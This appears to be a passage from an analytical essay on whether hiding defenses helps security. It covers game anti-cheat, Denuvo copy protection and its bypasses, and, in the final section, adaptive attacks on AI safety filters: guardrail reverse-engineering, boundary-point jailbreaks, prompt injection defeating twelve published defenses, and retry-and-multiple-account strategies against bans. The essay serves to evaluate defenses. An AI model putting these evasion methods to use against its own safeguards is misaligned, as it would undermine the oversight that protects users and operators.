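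The six games in the middle of the table show the opposite pattern for uptime. Among them, Battlefield 2042 has the strongest defense and the highest uptime, while Warzone has the weakest and the lowest. The overall correlation comes from the games at the top and bottom of the table, and the two games with the highest uptime had only four cheats between them.

The result for price is much stronger, but it is based on each game's average, which Collins and colleagues used because prices for individual cheats varied so much from site to site. Some sites charge about $15 for everything they sell and others more than $100, so a game's average depends partly on which sites serve it. Cheap sites staying away from Valorant would raise its average, but this would reflect Vanguard's strength only if they stayed away because they couldn't get past it.

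The case against other explanations is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that a game's age has a correlation of 0.443 with price but −0.297 with strength. Price and strength are so closely correlated that the two figures can't both be right for the same 11 games, and one probably has the wrong sign. Even with the sign corrected, 11 games are too few to rule out a moderate effect of age.

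Average uptime also hides large differences between cheats. Half or more of the Warzone cheats worked every day, so a minority that were down for much of the study must have lowered the average to 72.4%. The makers of those cheats may have been struggling to fix them or may have lost interest. Someone who wanted to cheat could have bought one of the others. In every game except Siege, sellers listed at least one cheat as working throughout the 37 days.

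Sellers also write their own status pages and have an incentive to call a cheat "working". Even a cheat that runs perfectly can get its user banned a week later.

None of this isolates the effect of secrecy. Only one of the 14 tests concerned obfuscation. It measured how random the bytes in a game's main file looked, because encrypted or compressed code looks more random than ordinary code. This can show that someone has scrambled the file but not how long it would take to unscramble. The other tests covered bans, checks for altered files, code injection, debugging tools and access to the kernel. Makers of the best-defended games combine most of these defenses, so the data can't show which of them raises the price of cheats.

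Some indirect evidence suggests that hiding how anti-cheats work adds little protection. Collins and colleagues learned how they work largely from public forums where cheat developers compare notes, and judged that the forums contained enough information to bypass most anti-cheats. Yet cheats for the best-defended games were still expensive. Some protections may never have appeared on the forums, but public discussion of the others evidently did not make them cheap to defeat.

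Alangari and Alharbi (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating*, reached a similar view. They rated obfuscation and other protections inside the game program "Low (Easily Bypassed)" and kernel anti-cheat "Very High". Their review covers 88 papers, but its evidence on commercial anti-cheat comes partly from Collins and colleagues' tests, so it is not independent confirmation.

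### Patches that break cheats

Renewing a defense leaves clearer traces in the data than keeping it secret does, because patches have dates. A cheat has to locate the game's data. To find a player's health, for instance, it may start from the place where the game loaded and follow a chain of fixed distances, called offsets. *Watching the Watchers*, presented by Collins, Muench and Chothia at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, explains that the offsets change when developers rebuild the game, and someone has to work them out again. Even an update unrelated to security can therefore break a cheat.

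Two updates to The Finals show how long cheats take to repair. Half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were monitoring for the game went down within a day of a small update, 1.4.1. A few days later, the developers released patch 1.5.0, which they said improved their anti-cheat policy. Five cheats then stopped working, and all five were back within two to seven days.

Suppose every update breaks a cheat and its maker needs four days to fix it. If updates come every 30 days, the cheat works 87% of the time. With weekly updates it works 43% of the time, and if updates come at least every four days, it never works. Updating that often could keep cheaters out permanently, as long as each update requires a new repair.

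### A different copy for every player

Ubisoft, the maker of Rainbow Six Siege, came close to testing this. In November 2022 it introduced QB, a system that gives players different versions of the game program. According to Collins and colleagues' Black Hat talk, everyone starts with the same basic build. When a player first runs the game, QB delivers a patch that makes that copy different from other players' copies, and it delivers further patches at fairly regular intervals.

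The patches change the offsets, so a cheat written for one copy reads the wrong locations in another. They also change the keys and methods the game uses to decrypt its data, and shuffle the order of the code.

Ubisoft did not explain any of this at first. Its *Understanding Anti-Cheat* (2021) had mentioned "the necessity of keeping initiatives secret", and its announcement of QB, *Anti-Cheat Status Update* (Ubi_Zurik, 2022), withheld the details "to protect its integrity". But players soon noticed that the game was receiving small updates every few hours with no visible effect. PC Gamer's *Rainbow Six Siege's secret new anti-cheat tactic is causing a stir* considered whether Ubisoft was constantly producing new versions or had made many different ones and was handing them out at random, and both guesses were close.

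QB kept working after people had guessed its design. Nine months after its launch, PC Gamer's *Ubisoft is smashing hackers by the thousands with 'QB'* (2023) reported Ubisoft's claims that the system had contributed to more than 10,000 bans and that several sellers had stopped making cheats for Siege. The early success therefore probably came from the extra work each new build created, not from hiding how QB operated.

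The effect did not last, and by August 2024 Ubisoft admitted that cheating had increased. According to the statement quoted in SiegeGG's *Ubisoft admit increase in cheater activity in Rainbow Six Siege during Y9S2*, cheat makers had updated their products to cope with QB, which "requires constant updating".

Cheat makers must have found methods that kept working after small updates, because otherwise no cheat would have lasted more than a few hours. At Black Hat, Collins and colleagues described two options: making a separate cheat for each build, which takes a lot of time, or writing one that searches the game for recognizable pieces of code and finds the data from there. The second option takes more skill, but it can work on builds the cheat maker has never seen.

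QB differs in an important way from the random memory layouts that protect servers. Someone attacking a server has to guess the layout or make the server leak it, so adding possible layouts adds work. A cheater's copy of Siege already contains the right offsets and the code that uses them, so nobody has to guess, however many builds Ubisoft makes. The builds only force cheat makers to repeat an analysis, which is no longer much of an obstacle once somebody automates it. AI agents, which have matched skilled people on small reverse-engineering jobs, may speed this up.

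Ubisoft has since judged its protections by how long they keep cheats away. Ubisoft's *Player Protection Update* (2024) reported in October that after the latest season began, cheats were down for "nearly an entire week" before their makers adapted. An update the season before had kept them down for less time. Siege has four seasons a year, so if cheats went down for a week at the start of each season and at no other time, they would be down for about 8% of the year. Ubisoft also adds protections between seasons, which should raise the figure somewhat.

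The uptime data fit this account. Siege was the only game in which every monitored cheat was down at some point, but a typical cheat was down for only about four days in 37. Occasional changes that break every cheat, followed by quick repairs, would produce this pattern. But Siege is only one game, and its anti-cheat also does many other things.

### Bans that arrive late

Game makers can also hide which cheats they have detected. If a player is banned within seconds of starting a cheat, the cheat's maker knows which version failed and can revise it and try again. Some companies therefore wait and ban many players at once, which players call a ban wave. Others use shadow bans, which restrict players without telling them.

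These tactics confuse researchers too. Collins, Muench and Chothia (2025), in *Playing Dirty Without Cheating*, described trying to get banned from popular games. Their difficulties included finding out whether a game had banned them and which of the many things they had tried had caused the ban.

Delaying bans can slow a cheat maker who is testing which techniques an anti-cheat detects, and it works best when extra accounts are expensive. One person can test ten techniques in an afternoon if bans are immediate, but needs ten months to test them one at a time if bans come once a month. Opening ten accounts and using a different technique on each would reveal all the results in a single round of bans. Many anti-cheats record the serial numbers of a computer's parts and ban the machine as well as the account, so ten accounts may require ten computers or a convincing way to fake the serial numbers.

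A delayed ban has the same advantage as Swire's hidden camera, which a burglar can pass many times without discovering. It also has a similar drawback, because cheaters go on ruining other people's games until the ban wave arrives. Collins and colleagues did not measure how much time the delay gains for the defense. Their tests gave the anti-cheat two full games to react, so a company that deliberately waits longer may have a better defense than its rank suggests.

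### Defenses that survive publication

Some of the methods that Collins and colleagues revealed at Black Hat should remain useful even though cheat makers can now read about them. To catch unsigned code in the kernel, for example, Vanguard prevents any code from running in areas of memory where cheats usually put theirs. When a cheat tries to run there, the processor raises an error, which Vanguard intercepts and examines. This method can catch a cheat that nobody has seen before. Cheat makers can now learn which areas to avoid, but they still have to find somewhere else to put their code.

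Vanguard also gives approved parts of the game a separate view of memory. Important values, such as opponents' positions and health, appear only in that view, so a program that reads the game's memory in the normal way won't find them. Even if a cheat's developer knows about the second view, the cheat still has to take control of the kernel or pass as an approved part of the game to read it.

Both methods require Vanguard to alter Windows at a very low level. To keep its trap in place, Vanguard disables part of the system that protects the Windows kernel from changes. Players have to trust the game company with that power, and some objected strongly when Vanguard first came out.

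### Hardware cheats

Players who can't get past kernel-level anti-cheat can use a direct memory access (DMA) card, which plugs into the computer and reads its memory without going through the processor or Windows. This circumvents anti-cheat that watches programs, because there is no program to find. The cards are also expensive. PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) reported that when an update to Vanguard blocked many of them in May 2026, Riot Games, the maker of Valorant, congratulated their owners on "a brand new $6k paperweight".

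Anti-cheat software can look for a DMA card by checking the identity that each device in the computer reports. Card makers respond by changing the card's built-in software so that it reports itself as something harmless, such as a network card. The anti-cheat can then check whether the device also behaves like a network card, and the card makers can improve the imitation. Here the attackers rely on obscurity, and they have the same problem as everyone else who does, because a disguise that many customers use is worth studying. Most of the cards that Vanguard blocked in May were posing as storage devices.

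The alternative is to control what memory devices can read, regardless of what they claim to be. Modern computers have a component called an IOMMU that checks each device's access to memory. If the IOMMU has restricted a card's access, disguising the card better does not get around the restriction.

In 2025, Riot's researchers discovered that the built-in software on some motherboards reported to Windows that the protection was on, but had failed to start the IOMMU properly in the first moments after the computer was switched on. A card could use that gap to insert code before Windows and Vanguard loaded. The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) confirmed that an attacker with physical access could read or change memory this way.

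Riot Games told the manufacturers about the flaw privately and announced it in December 2025, once Asus, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock had prepared updates. Temporary secrecy was useful here because it let the manufacturers finish the repair. Riot then began blocking players whose computers or play looked suspicious from running Valorant until they installed the update, and was considering the same rule for everyone in the top ranks.

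Riot said the flaw would otherwise have "completely nullified" every existing defense against DMA cards. Hardware checks can therefore fail badly even though they don't depend on hiding a design. But once a motherboard has the update, knowing about the old flaw no longer helps an attacker, whereas a cheat maker who has learned to search for recognizable code can use the same skill on the next build.

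### The move to hardware checks

Game companies increasingly require players to turn on publicly documented security features. Secure Boot checks the signature of each piece of software as the computer starts. Virtualization-based security, or VBS, isolates the most sensitive parts of Windows. A TPM, or Trusted Platform Module, is a chip that records what the computer loaded and signs the record with a key stored in the chip. The game company can use that record to check that the other features are on.

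This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, because the standards are public and the secret is a key. Someone who extracted the key from one chip could fake records from that chip, but would learn nothing about the keys in other computers.

By early 2026, Valorant, Battlefield 6, Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 and Arc Raiders all used Secure Boot, according to PCGamesN's *Ubisoft promises "important changes" to Rainbow Six Siege X including Secure Boot*. In a statement quoted by The FPS Review, Battlefield's publisher EA told players that requiring Secure Boot helps against cheats that load while Windows is starting, cheats in the kernel and fake hardware identities. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM chip, says the chip could stop banned players from disguising their computers as new ones.

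Siege is moving the same way. In *Rainbow Six Siege Community Checkpoint* (August 2026), Ubisoft announced that players in the game's new top division would need Secure Boot, VBS and a TPM, and called this the game's most significant anti-cheat update since launch. Ubisoft had refused to say how QB worked, but it explained each part of the new system in advance. It is also adding a new kernel anti-cheat, so it still plans to monitor players' computers.

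Ubisoft said the current season had the fewest reports of cheating in recent seasons, except in high-ranked matches, where it planned to introduce the new checks. Player reports are a rough measure and can't show how much the hardware requirements will help. Christopher Budgen, who works on Siege, told Stevivor that some cheats "won't even be able to boot", but he presented the requirement as one more problem for cheat sellers to solve rather than the end of cheating.

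*TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes replacing kernel anti-cheat on Linux with a TPM, a chip that would report every program file the computer loads. But a player with administrator rights can insert code directly into a running game without changing the report, because no file loads. *TPM-Attest* recommends a Linux setting that stops even administrators from tampering with running programs this way. The check on loaded files has to be combined with a barrier against later changes, much as randomized memory works best when attackers can't also run their own code.

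A game maker can avoid part of the problem by keeping the secret off the player's computer. Alangari and Alharbi describe designs in which the server sends each player only what that player needs to see. A wallhack then has nothing to reveal, however well its maker understands the game. In one comparison they cite, designs that don't trust the player's computer get the top score of 4 for resistance to tampering, while hiding values in memory gets a 2. But the server has to do more work, and in a fast shooter players notice even a small extra delay.

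It also doesn't stop aimbots, which only need to find opponents who are in view. An aimbot can run on a separate machine that processes the screen image and sends back mouse movements. Because this setup never reads the game's memory, secret offsets and hardware checks don't stop it. The server can still check for players whose aim is too good, but aimbot makers have started adding human-looking mistakes.

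## Game copy protection: what delay is worth and how long it lasted

Someone who breaks the copy protection on a single-player game has to succeed only once, because anyone can then download the pirated copy and later updates don't affect it. The maker of a cheat for an online game, by contrast, has to keep it working after every update.

Publishers buy copy protection because a big game earns most of its money soon after release. The best-known product is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by the Austrian company Denuvo, which the security firm Irdeto now owns. Pirates have been attacking it since 2014, and an economist has estimated what their successes cost, which gives a rough price for delay.

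### How Denuvo protects a game

Older games often checked for a genuine disc. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, someone with middling skills could get past such a check in an afternoon. Denuvo instead ties each copy to the buyer's computer. It fingerprints the hardware and keeps checking it while the game runs. It also limits how many machines the buyer can activate the game on and periodically contacts the company's servers.

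Denuvo builds these checks into the game's own program and obfuscates them. Some of the code runs on an invented virtual processor, one of the heavier kinds of obfuscation. A crack, in the strict sense, is an altered copy of the program with the checks removed or disabled.

Attackers can study a game's copy protection unobserved, so publishers don't expect it to hold forever. Its stated purpose on PC games has long been to protect the first weeks of sales.

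### Eleven years of new versions

Crackers took about a month to break the first version of Denuvo in 2014, which was extremely slow by their standards. An upgraded version then held for about a year and a half, and the leading crackers almost gave up. By 2017 they were releasing cracked games on launch day again. Around 2018 Denuvo added VMProtect, a commercial obfuscator, and cracks once more took weeks or months per game, until the crackers caught up in 2019.

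Denuvo sometimes had a replacement ready before it needed one. When an Italian group called CPY cracked version 4.8, TechPowerUp reported that the company had already quietly added a new version to a game that was on sale, *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite*. Moving-target defenses rely on this kind of renewal, but a new version can only protect copies that nobody has cracked yet.

Denuvo did better than ever from 2020 to 2025, when most games stayed uncracked and the rest were usually cracked long after release. But Tom's Hardware also notes that apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were trying to crack it in those years. The work takes rare skill and a lot of free time, and is largely unpaid. With so few attackers, one person losing interest could add months to the average delay even if the code hadn't improved.

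### What an early crack costs

William Volckmann, of the University of North Carolina, studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on the online store Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Simply comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games would have been misleading. If crackers prefer popular games, for example, cracked games might sell better even if piracy hurts their sales.

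Volckmann therefore looked for characteristics that could predict an early crack. Neither price nor user ratings did, according to heise's *Games*, and TechSpot reports that popularity, genre and gameplay did not either. Volckmann concluded that the timing was effectively random and used that randomness to estimate the effect of piracy. TweakTown quotes him describing this approach.

Suppose crackers break one game's protection in its third week while a similar game is still uncracked. If only luck decided which game was cracked first, the uncracked game's sales show roughly how the other would have sold without the crack. A single pair would prove little, but averaging over many games gives an estimate of how much revenue a crack costs and how that loss changes with the game's age.

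A crack in the first week reduced revenue by about 20%, while a crack after six weeks reduced it by about 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. If Denuvo lasted at least twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero, because most people who would pay full price had already bought the game.

Press accounts give different averages. Slashdot says cracks cost publishers 19% of revenue on average, while heise puts the loss at an average of 15% and a median of 20%. TechSpot also gives 15%, but as the average share of revenue that Denuvo protected rather than the loss after a crack.

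TechSpot's reading fits the numbers best. If more than half of the games went uncracked for twelve weeks, Denuvo saved the full 20% for the median game, and early cracks pulled the mean down to 15%. In that case, Denuvo delivered about three quarters of the benefit of unbreakable protection.

### Objections to the estimate

Volckmann had no sales figures, so he used Steam user reviews and player counts as stand-ins. Pirates can't easily inflate the number of reviews, since Steam accepts them only from accounts that have the game. But if customers who switch to piracy write more reviews than other customers, a crack will reduce reviews more than sales, and the estimated loss will be too high. Player counts are also an imperfect measure of sales, because someone who stops playing a game has still paid for it.

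The evidence that cracks come at random is weaker than it sounds. A study of only 86 games could easily miss a moderate departure from randomness. If crackers favored games that were going to keep selling well, those sales would hide part of the damage from cracking, and the estimated loss would be too low. TechSpot also notes that the timing looked random only among games that interested piracy groups.

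The study also included only games with Denuvo, so its comparison can measure what a crack costs a protected game, but not how many customers Denuvo itself drives away. Many players say Denuvo makes games stutter, which the company denies, and they dislike depending on its servers. *Studie*, a notice from the Rotterdam School of Management, mentions research suggesting that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. Volckmann thought publishers could remove Denuvo after three months with minimal losses, and might even gain some customers who strongly dislike it. Several publishers have removed it, some around release day.

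Even with these weaknesses, his estimate is far better than the industry's usual arithmetic. Irdeto tracked a major sports game that had no such protection and that pirates cracked on its release day. It counted 355,664 illegal downloads in two weeks and put the potential loss at $21,336,283, or $59.99 per download, DSOGaming reported. This assumes every download replaced a full-price sale.

Irdeto also stressed that 12% of the downloads came on the first day. That is more than the 7% a day that an even spread over two weeks would have given, but most of the downloads still came later. One more day of protection would have been worth something to the publisher, though much less than several more weeks.

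### Putting a price on delay

Let L(t) be the total harm if attackers first succeed at time t. Delaying them from the start until time t is then worth L(0) − L(t), and the share of the harm that the delay prevents is

V(t) = 1 − L(t) / L(0)

By Volckmann's estimates, a game that would earn $100 million if nobody ever cracked it loses about $20 million if it is cracked immediately and $5 million if it is cracked after six weeks. The first six weeks of protection are therefore worth $15 million, or 75% of the possible loss. The next six weeks are worth about $5 million, and further delay is worth almost nothing.

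The same delay can be worth much less outside games. Suppose a police force uses a radio system for 25 years, and an eavesdropper who breaks the cipher learns equally valuable things every week until the system is retired. A six-week delay then prevents only 6 of about 1,300 weeks of eavesdropping. If a thief wants to publish a hospital's patient records, a single success does all the harm, and it would be about as bad next year as today.

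| Harm | Prevented by 6 weeks' delay | Prevented by 12 weeks' delay | Prevented by 1 year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales of a new game | 75% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Eavesdropping on a radio system for 25 years | 0.5% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Publication of patient records | None | None | None |

The last row assumes that the hospital does nothing with the extra time. If it will finish installing a much stronger defense in ten weeks, a ten-week delay prevents all of the harm, though a six-week delay still prevents none. A defender facing this kind of harm therefore needs the delay to last until the repair is finished. A game publisher can benefit from delay without repairing anything, because a crack does less harm the later it comes.

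A count of cracked games is a poor measure of how well copy protection is working. A crack on launch day can cost the publisher millions, and a crack of a five-year-old football game costs it almost nothing, but each adds one to the count.

### Bypasses beneath the operating system

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new way past Denuvo on the game *Persona 5 Royal* and published documentation. Other groups soon applied the idea to more games. The method is a bypass rather than a crack because it leaves Denuvo's code in the game and deceives it using a hypervisor, a type of software that runs beneath the operating system.

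The delay on new games then collapsed. Tom's Hardware reported that pirates released *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of its launch and *Crimson Desert* on its launch day. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported that a bypass for *Pragmata* appeared two days before the game's official launch. In April 2026, members of the CrackWatch forum said that pirates had cracked or bypassed every Denuvo game except virtual reality games.

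Most of those games were old enough that, by Volckmann's estimates, little revenue was still at risk. The launch-day releases did most of the damage, because they left publishers with none of the delay they had paid for.

Publishers may still have lost less than 20% of their revenue, because Volckmann's figure comes from a period before these bypasses, when pirates could usually download a crack and play. To use a bypass, they had to turn off important Windows security features and give software from an anonymous group complete control of their computers. Some well-known distributors of pirated games refused to carry the bypasses until their makers reduced the requirements. Players unwilling to take the risk had to buy the game or wait for an ordinary crack.

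Irdeto said at the end of March that it was working on updated versions for the affected games. It promised that the changes would not slow games down and that it would not move Denuvo beneath the operating system as well. Denuvo runs as an ordinary program and installs no drivers. Kirigiri, who released some of the bypasses, argued that Denuvo would therefore never be able to detect them properly.

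Another possible response is to check with a server more often. But if the server only confirms that a license is valid, an attacker can still interfere with the program on the player's computer that acts on the answer. A server that supplies something the game can't run without is harder to replace.

Either kind of check inconveniences customers with poor internet connections, and a game that depends on a server stops working when the company shuts the server down. A publisher could limit both problems by requiring frequent checks for the first twelve weeks and then removing them. If Volckmann is right, this would cost the publisher little.

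### Whether attackers learned the hidden code

The attackers bypassed Denuvo without having to understand most of what it had hidden. DenuvOwO, the group that released the most prominent bypasses, covered more than 60 games. Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, notes that the group tricked the protection rather than removing it. That is why the attackers could move so quickly from one game to the next.

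Other crackers learned the hidden code. In spring 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that nobody had yet published a true crack of recent Denuvo versions. By mid-September, voices38 had cracked *Pragmata*, *Resident Evil Requiem* and the James Bond game *007 First Light*, among many others. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that these are traditional cracks, which patch Denuvo's checks directly. They are popular because users can leave their security features on.

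Cracks were also coming faster. Voices38 released five Denuvo cracks on a single day in early September. AI agents could have contributed, but so could years of practice on the same product. Soon afterward, a group called RUNE removed both Denuvo and VMProtect from *Assassin's Creed Mirage* and presented the result as a proof of concept (Kicevski, 2026, *Assassin's Creed Mirage Crack Removes Denuvo and VMProtect*).

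Publishers still had more time before direct cracks than before bypasses. *Pragmata* had no protection from a bypass even on launch day, while voices38 cracked it directly at some point in the following five months. If that crack took more than twelve weeks, the obfuscation worked against the person who had to read it, and failed only because other people bypassed it.

### The lawsuit and what followed

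On September 14, 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on a part of US law that forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It asked for damages and an order barring voices38 from cracking any current or future Denuvo game. The list of 26 left out *Persona 3 Reload* and *Star Wars Outlaws*, which voices38 had also recently cracked. Voices38 responded publicly, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal," according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026).

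The lawsuit had more effect on people it didn't name. DenuvOwO, the most prominent bypass group, had disbanded by September 27, and a member confirmed that the lawsuit was the reason. But MKDev's documentation of the method had been public since December, and a forum user quoted by Sobiraj suspected that every DenuvOwO release contained the source code, in which case others could easily take over.

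Denuvo then tried to find out who voices38 was by subpoenaing Discord, Reddit and Valve in October. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Discord had only a deleted username, and that Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs Steam, supplied records for seven accounts with different billing names and logins from several countries, including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan. Someone had deleted one of the accounts on the day the court approved the subpoenas. In November, Denuvo asked for another 90 days.

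Denuvo may have regained some of the delay it once provided, because new games no longer face DenuvOwO on launch day and cracking a game directly usually takes longer than bypassing its protection. But this depends on other groups not using the bypass, and it could end as soon as one decides the legal risk is acceptable. A technical recovery would mean that new games stayed protected for their first twelve weeks even while capable groups were trying to bypass them.

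Voices38 has kept releasing new cracks since October, starting with *Atomfall*. In November the cracker announced one for *Phantom Blade Zero* from a new Reddit account, "v0ices38", spelled with a zero.

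## Tests of AI safety filters against adaptive attackers

AI companies can hide much more about their defenses than game publishers can. A pirate can study Denuvo on their own computer, but an attacker usually can't get a copy of a commercial AI service's safety filter because it runs on the company's servers. Outsiders see only how the filter affects the answers they receive.

This secrecy protects a filter only if attackers need the information that the company withholds. Researchers tested this on programs that label pictures several years before ChatGPT was released.

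### Image classifiers that hid their gradients

An image classifier may mislabel a picture after changes that a person would hardly notice. Attackers usually find these changes by computing a gradient, which shows how the classifier's output would shift if each pixel became a little brighter or darker. They adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, compute a new gradient and repeat.

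Many defenses scored well against standard attacks by spoiling the gradient those attacks relied on. Some added a processing step that made the gradient misleading, and others altered every picture at random before classifying it, so that the gradient kept changing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that a classifier could score well in this way without becoming any less vulnerable. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke more defenses with attacks aimed at the weak parts of each one.

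In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested a defense called k-Winners-Take-All. They searched for small changes to pictures that would fool the classifier, either by following the gradient or by trying evenly spaced points on a grid. On an undefended classifier, a single run of the gradient search found 92% of the pictures that any of their methods could get misclassified. On the defended classifier, it found only 63%, but the grid search still found 95%. The defense had made the gradient search less effective without removing the weaknesses.

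Attackers could prepare for random alterations, which had seemed more promising because nobody can predict them. They could apply the same kinds themselves and look for a change that fooled the classifier most of the time.

Lucas and colleagues tested how much randomness contributed to three randomized defenses by making versions that reused the same random noise for every picture. Two held up about as well as before. The third adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. It classified 88% of attacked pictures correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 88% when it alternated among three fixed patterns. Most of the protection therefore came from the cleaning or from combining several noisy copies, and neither requires a secret.

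### What a filter hides and what it reveals

A safety filter may check the user's request, the model's answer or the model's internal activity as it writes. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of such filters, describe the outcome as "allow" or "block", with a stock refusal replacing any blocked answer. A company can keep nearly everything else secret:

- the filter's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and would let an attacker compute gradients
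- the training data, which would show what kinds of request the filter has never seen
- the score the filter gives each request and the threshold for blocking, which would show how close a blocked request came to passing
- the reason for a refusal, which would suggest what to change

The score is especially useful to attackers who can't get the weights. Like the keypad that clicks whenever a digit is right, it shows partial progress. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a different survey with the same short title, attribute the success of score-based attacks to this feedback. Withholding reasons is a harder choice, because an innocent user can't tell from an unexplained refusal how to rephrase the request.

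A company can't hide whether it answered a request. Each decision reveals at most one bit of information, but attackers can collect many decisions. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, found that these decisions are enough to approximate a filter's rules. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in a February paper from the UK AI Security Institute, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, reported that an automated attack had defeated filters protecting Anthropic and OpenAI models by learning only whether each request was blocked.

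### Twelve defenses, tested again

Developers often test defenses for language models on a fixed list of known attacks, or with automated attacks not adapted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses. The developers of most of these defenses had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Some of the defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's interests. The researchers used automated attackers that revised their attempts based on the results of earlier ones. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the defenses for $20,000 in prizes. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

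| How the defense works | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds or repeats instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Adds or repeats instructions | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Trains the model on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters what the model reads or writes | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
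| Filters what the model reads or writes | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a test hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| Runs a test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test setup where they could, so the percentages don't rank the defenses against one another.

The result for MELON is the most direct measure of how much secrecy helped. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless hidden instruction in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the user's request can't have caused it, so something in the material the agent read probably did. Attackers who knew nothing about this test succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who knew all about it, so secrecy helped only a little. If attempts were independent, an uninformed attacker would reach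 a 94% success rate with one retry.

The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Model Armor, a commercial Google product, even though its workings are not public. However, the attackers received the filters' scores as well as their decisions, so this result doesn't show how well Model Armor would resist the attack with its scores hidden.

The human competitors beat every challenge without knowing that they might be facing a defense. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which someone planting instructions in a stranger's email couldn't do.

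Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defense was to break. They argued that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. All 12 defenses failed by that standard, which is the right one for judging whether protection is permanent. But the study can't show how long the defenses would delay an attacker, because it counts a break that takes an hour the same as one that takes a month. The researchers still thought filters were worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

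Some defenses hold up in adaptive tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from models in nine setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is possible when the operator knows exactly what must not get out. Operators trying to block weapons advice have no exact list of forbidden text, so their filters must classify answers by their meaning.

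### Retries and bans

An attacker can exploit a randomized filter, but not a fixed one, by sending the same request again. Lucas and colleagues call this weakness the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in.

Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful requests. If it always makes the same decision about the same request, repeating a blocked request won't help. If it instead decides at random, so that each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 tries and more than 99% for 500.

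An attacker facing a fixed filter has to keep changing the request, so the tries are unlikely to be independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures Anthropic published in November 2025 for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates were probably lower because some targets are much harder than others, so the average for one try overstates the attacker's chances against the hard ones. Even so, a defense that stops 95% of single tries can fail most of the time against a persistent attacker.

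Retries are less useful if they can cost the attacker an account. Let *s* be the chance that a try succeeds and *b* the chance that a failed try leads to a ban. Each try ends in success with probability *s* and in a ban with probability (1 − *s*)*b*, and otherwise the attacker goes on. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

P = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

If the filter misses 1% of attempts and each blocked attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker with one account has a 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%, chance of getting through before being banned. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. The table compares these results with those for a stricter policy and a better filter.

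| Requests missed | Chance of a ban per failed try | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts | Accounts needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | Certain, given time | Certain, given time | 1 |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% | 4 |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 18% | 35 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% | 347 |

The effectiveness of bans therefore depends on how well the company can limit the supply of accounts. If creating an account takes only an email address and a minute, even 347 bans may not stop a determined attacker. Game companies have the same problem, which is why some require a phone number or ban the player's hardware.

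Strict bans also hurt innocent people. If a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year has about a 5% chance of losing their account under the 5% policy and a 39% chance under the 50% policy. A company can avoid most of these mistakes by waiting until an account has had several requests blocked, but that also lets attackers make a few blocked attempts without risking a ban.

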